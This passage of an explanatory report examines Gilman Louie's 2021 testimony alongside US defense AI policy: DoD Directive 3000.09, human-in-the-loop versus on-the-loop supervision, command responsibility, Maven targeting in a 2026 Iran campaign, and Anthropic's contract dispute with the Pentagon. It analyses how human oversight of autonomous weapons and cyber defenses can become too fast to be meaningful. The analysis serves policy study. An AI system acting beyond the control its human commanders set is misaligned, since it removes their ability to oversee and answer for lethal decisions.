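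These totals cover every kind of job, but the technical offices were hit hard. The Defense Digital Service brought fast, Silicon Valley-style fixes to the Pentagon. TechRadar's *The entire Pentagon defense technology team is resigning* reported that 11 of its 14 members planned to take the resignation offer by the end of April 2025, and attributed the departures to pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several senior people who had left the AI office, including its heads of analytics and acquisition. The office's new chief, Douglas Matty, took over in April and was leaving by December.

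The AI office also closed its technology directorate. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had strong technical staff. That claim is hard to check without a reliable count of AI specialists.

Louie's explanation does not fit these departures well. Many people left because the administration encouraged them to, and some because they objected to its policies, which a course on AI for generals would not have changed. WHYY's *Federal technology staffers resign rather than help Musk and DOGE* reported that more than 20 civil servants had quit DOGE itself in February, refusing to use their skills to "dismantle critical public services."

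### Pay, clearances and data

Soong came closer to Louie's view. He said the CIA's greatest barriers to adopting AI were culture and talent, ahead of technology. He wanted experts in intelligence work who also understood AI well enough to apply it, and he thought the mission could make up for lower salaries. Stanley was less sure. He said young specialists see contractors doing the same work on more attractive terms, and that "the mission only goes so far." At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in January, a senator made a similar point about cyber staff. That month Hegseth, who evidently thought pay mattered, ordered the whole department to use special hiring and pay authorities for AI jobs.

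Schmidt said in 2021 that the people he met did not, fundamentally, leave for money. But they had already accepted government salaries, so his evidence is of little use for understanding people who never applied. Pay probably matters more for recruiting people, and the work itself more for keeping them. Clearances also affect recruiting, because good candidates can take other jobs while they wait to be cleared. Clyburn mentioned frustration with getting started in government jobs, though she did not blame clearances.

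Poor data can also drive specialists away. A source told Defense One that just bringing in a data source to help train an AI platform could take months of review. An engineer who spends those months waiting has a reason to leave, even if the pay is good and the commander understands the technology.

The strongest evidence for Louie's emphasis on senior officers comes from US Special Operations Command, where Work and Schmidt saw "remarkable advances" after the commander made AI a personal mission and built a team for it. Advana shows the limits of such support. Pressure from senior leaders brought in tens of thousands of users, but the platform could not serve them. DoD could test Louie's account by asking departing specialists why they are leaving and by comparing commands whose leaders have and have not had the training. It would first have to finish identifying its specialists.

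## Using AI lawfully and under human command

At the 2021 hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked what it would take to keep human judgment over defense decisions. According to the House Armed Services Committee transcript, Louie replied that the United States must continue to comply with international humanitarian law, and that "humans, commanders" must answer for deploying AI-enabled weapons on the battlefield. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Louie thought that complying with it set the United States apart from some of its competitors. He discussed the subject at greater length in a 43-minute WBUR audio interview, *Gilman Louie On The Global AI Warfare And Its Ethical Challenges*, in July 2021.

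Work had answered Khanna first and promised more than Louie did, saying that a human would always make the decisions over human life. He also presented the commission's recommendation that the United States declare that machines will never have the authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike, and that it ask its rivals to agree. Louie did not discuss nuclear weapons at the hearing.

### Directive 3000.09

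Both men cited DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version then in force was *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), with administrative changes from 2017. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* replaced it on January 25, 2023. The new directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human ..."

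The words "appropriate levels" are flexible, since the right level could be low for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles and high for a strike in a city. Work left out "levels" when he paraphrased the rule for Khanna, and his assurance that a human would always decide is stricter than the rule. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each action. A human on the loop, by contrast, supervises and can intervene while the machine acts. The phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in DoD policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision. The confusion continued in June 2026, when a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always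 been in the loop."

A weapon counts as autonomous if, "once activated," it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a munition that engineers could now build, which flies to an area and checks one image after another until it finds a Russian tank, then destroys it. A trained person launches it but cannot call it back. It would be autonomous because the directive does not treat a model of tank as a target that an operator has selected. The same munition could count as semi-autonomous if the crew instead picked out a particular formation of tanks and sent it after those. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* questions whether these definitions distinguish finely enough between kinds of target groups.

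Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions and that its operators can understand it. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

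A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms or targets take it outside what officials approved. This is in tension with Louie's view of software as a continual process, because someone has to decide what each update requires. An update that helps a munition recognize tanks in fog probably needs tests but no new approval, while one that lets it attack trucks probably needs both.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. DoD has disclosed little about how it applies them or to which weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The policy may also have changed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. It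 is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest confirmed version.

The number of weapons to review will probably grow. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 2027. Its mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities," according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Three senior officials can study a few weapons a year closely, but they would have less time for each if the command produced dozens of new designs.

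### In the loop and on the loop

Louie wanted people to have a smaller role in cyber defense. When Representative Mark DeSaulnier asked him about botnets, networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls, Louie said that AI-driven botnets attack at machine speed while American defenses still had "people in the loop rather than on the loop," and he called this a losing strategy.

Suppose an intruder's software takes over a new computer in an office network every ten seconds. A defensive program detects the first one immediately, but an analyst needs five minutes to approve cutting it off. By then the intruder has taken over about 30 more. If the program may cut off infected machines by itself while the analyst watches, the attack can end with the first. If it cuts off a machine by mistake, an employee loses a connection until the analyst restores it.

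This is compatible with Louie's insistence on accountability for weapons. He said that commanders must answer for deploying a weapon, which does not require them to approve each thing it does. Similarly, the official who switches on the defensive program decides what it may cut off, and can answer for that decision without seeing every case. Work's promise is harder to reconcile with machine-speed defense, at least where lives are at stake, because he said that a human would make the decisions.

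The directive makes a similar allowance for weapons. A ship's crew may have no time to approve each shot at a volley of missiles, so a system that defends the ship against such an attack does not need the senior review. The exemption applies only if an operator supervises the system and can stop it, and only if it targets equipment rather than people.

Louie's position is less clear on defensive actions abroad. He also told DeSaulnier that the country had to "defend forward," because strengthening its defenses and waiting for attacks had failed. But the computers in a botnet usually belong to bystanders. A program that disabled a hijacked server abroad might shut down a hospital's records, and an analyst could not undo the harm by restoring a connection. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities. The law of war would still apply in an armed conflict, but Louie did not say at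 the hearing how far an automated defense should be allowed to act beyond the networks it protects.

### Judgment at machine speed

The main objection to putting people on the loop is that a supervisor may not have time to judge the machine's decisions. If it makes 20 a minute, the supervisor has three seconds for each, and by the time they have a reason to press the stop button, the machine has gone on to other decisions. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive, described a possible future in which war moves too fast for people to control. Some Chinese scholars call this a "battlefield singularity." Scharre thought it might take several decades.

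If that happens, holding the commander accountable could become unfair or impossible. Under command responsibility, commanders generally answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, and if it fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, it is hard to say what the commander should have known. A court might then either punish someone who had no real control or find nobody responsible.

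One reply is that people can do most of the judging beforehand. With the tank-hunting munition, a commander can check before launch that civilians have left a valley, and limit the munition to that valley for 20 minutes. Testers will already have measured how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. The commander's judgment will probably still hold when the munition strikes, because little can change in 20 minutes. If the same munition circled a highway for a day, the judgment would be out of date within the hour, and launching it would be reckless. In both cases, the launch is a specific decision that a court can examine.

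*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and that an AI system can record in detail the information it considered and the options it rejected. Investigators can use that record as evidence to hold a commander to account. On this view, the real ethical problem is that a machine's behavior may be too hard to predict.

This reply is convincing for a weapon with a narrow task, a small area and a short time limit. It is less convincing when the machine has to weigh civilian harm against military gain, because both can change by the minute and no test can settle the balance in advance. It also holds only if the enemy does not tamper with the machine's inputs, and Louie warned that adversaries would. The records help mostly after the harm, and they may not show whether the commander understood what the machine was doing. Louie's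 standard therefore depends heavily on the training he wanted for senior officers, because a commander's approval means little if the commander doesn't know when the system fails.

### Operation Epic Fury

The 2026 campaign against Iran tested these ideas on a large scale, though mostly with Maven, software that helps people choose targets. Maven grew out of a program that DoD began in April 2017 to apply AI to targeting and logistics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command responsible for the Middle East, confirmed that the command used AI in various ways but said that humans made the final decisions to strike. Keeping humans in the loop in this way goes further than Louie asked.

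The pace still raises the same objection, because an approval given in too little time is as meaningless as supervision at machine speed, even though a person is formally in the loop. Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. Ten teams working continuously would have had 42 minutes for each target, or 21 if software doubled the daily number and the number of teams stayed the same.

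The average doesn't show that this happened. Planners can study an air base for years before a war, so they may have scrutinized many of the targets at length, while they might have had only a few minutes for a mobile missile launcher. Better evidence would be how often reviewers rejected targets the software suggested, how long they took, and how closely civilian deaths matched the estimates made before each strike. DoD could also compare results on slow and busy days. If reviewers rejected far fewer targets on the busy days, the extra speed probably made their judgment worse.

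The directive covers weapon systems, and a program that ranks targets for a pilot to bomb may not count as one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that DoD should treat the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would fit Louie's principle well, since a commander who relies on such a chain is deploying it much as they would a missile.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

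The other test of 2026 was over who sets the limits on a commercial model. In his "AI-first" memorandum in January, Hegseth also told DoD to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to keep two restrictions in its contract. According to WHYY's *AI and the future of warfare*, these ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons with no human involved in the decision to kill. Military officials said they would keep to lawful uses but would not accept the company's restrictions, and the Pentagon ended the contract. The military had reportedly used Claude in its strikes on Iran and Venezuela.

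Anthropic's restriction on weapons was stricter than both the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, and the principle Louie stated in 2021. The Pentagon's position on responsibility is close to his. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself." A rule of "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. The surveillance restriction mattered because Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance even where a government lawyer might find it legal.

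In 2021 Louie said of companies that did not want to work with the government, "There are some, of course, who will opt out, and that's the American way." Unlike China, he said, the United States does not compel companies to work for it. His remark was about firms that stay away altogether, so it does not cover Anthropic, which had taken the work and wanted conditions on it. A customer may also reject terms it dislikes, so the government's decision to end the contract was consistent with what he said.

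Other government actions are harder to reconcile with a free choice for companies. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as coercive and unprecedented. The June memorandum then told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* assesses the memorandum, which many observers took as a response to the Anthropic fight. Under these rules a company can still refuse the government's terms, but it may lose business with other contractors too.

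Louie does not appear to have commented publicly on the Iran campaign or the Anthropic dispute, and his 2021 remarks are too general to show which side he would take.

The dispute also affects whether commanders can answer for what they deploy. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A commander can hardly answer for a model that its maker might switch off during a battle. But the maker usually knows best where the model fails. If a company warns that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets alone, a commander who uses it that way would, under Louie's standard, have to explain why they ignored the warning.
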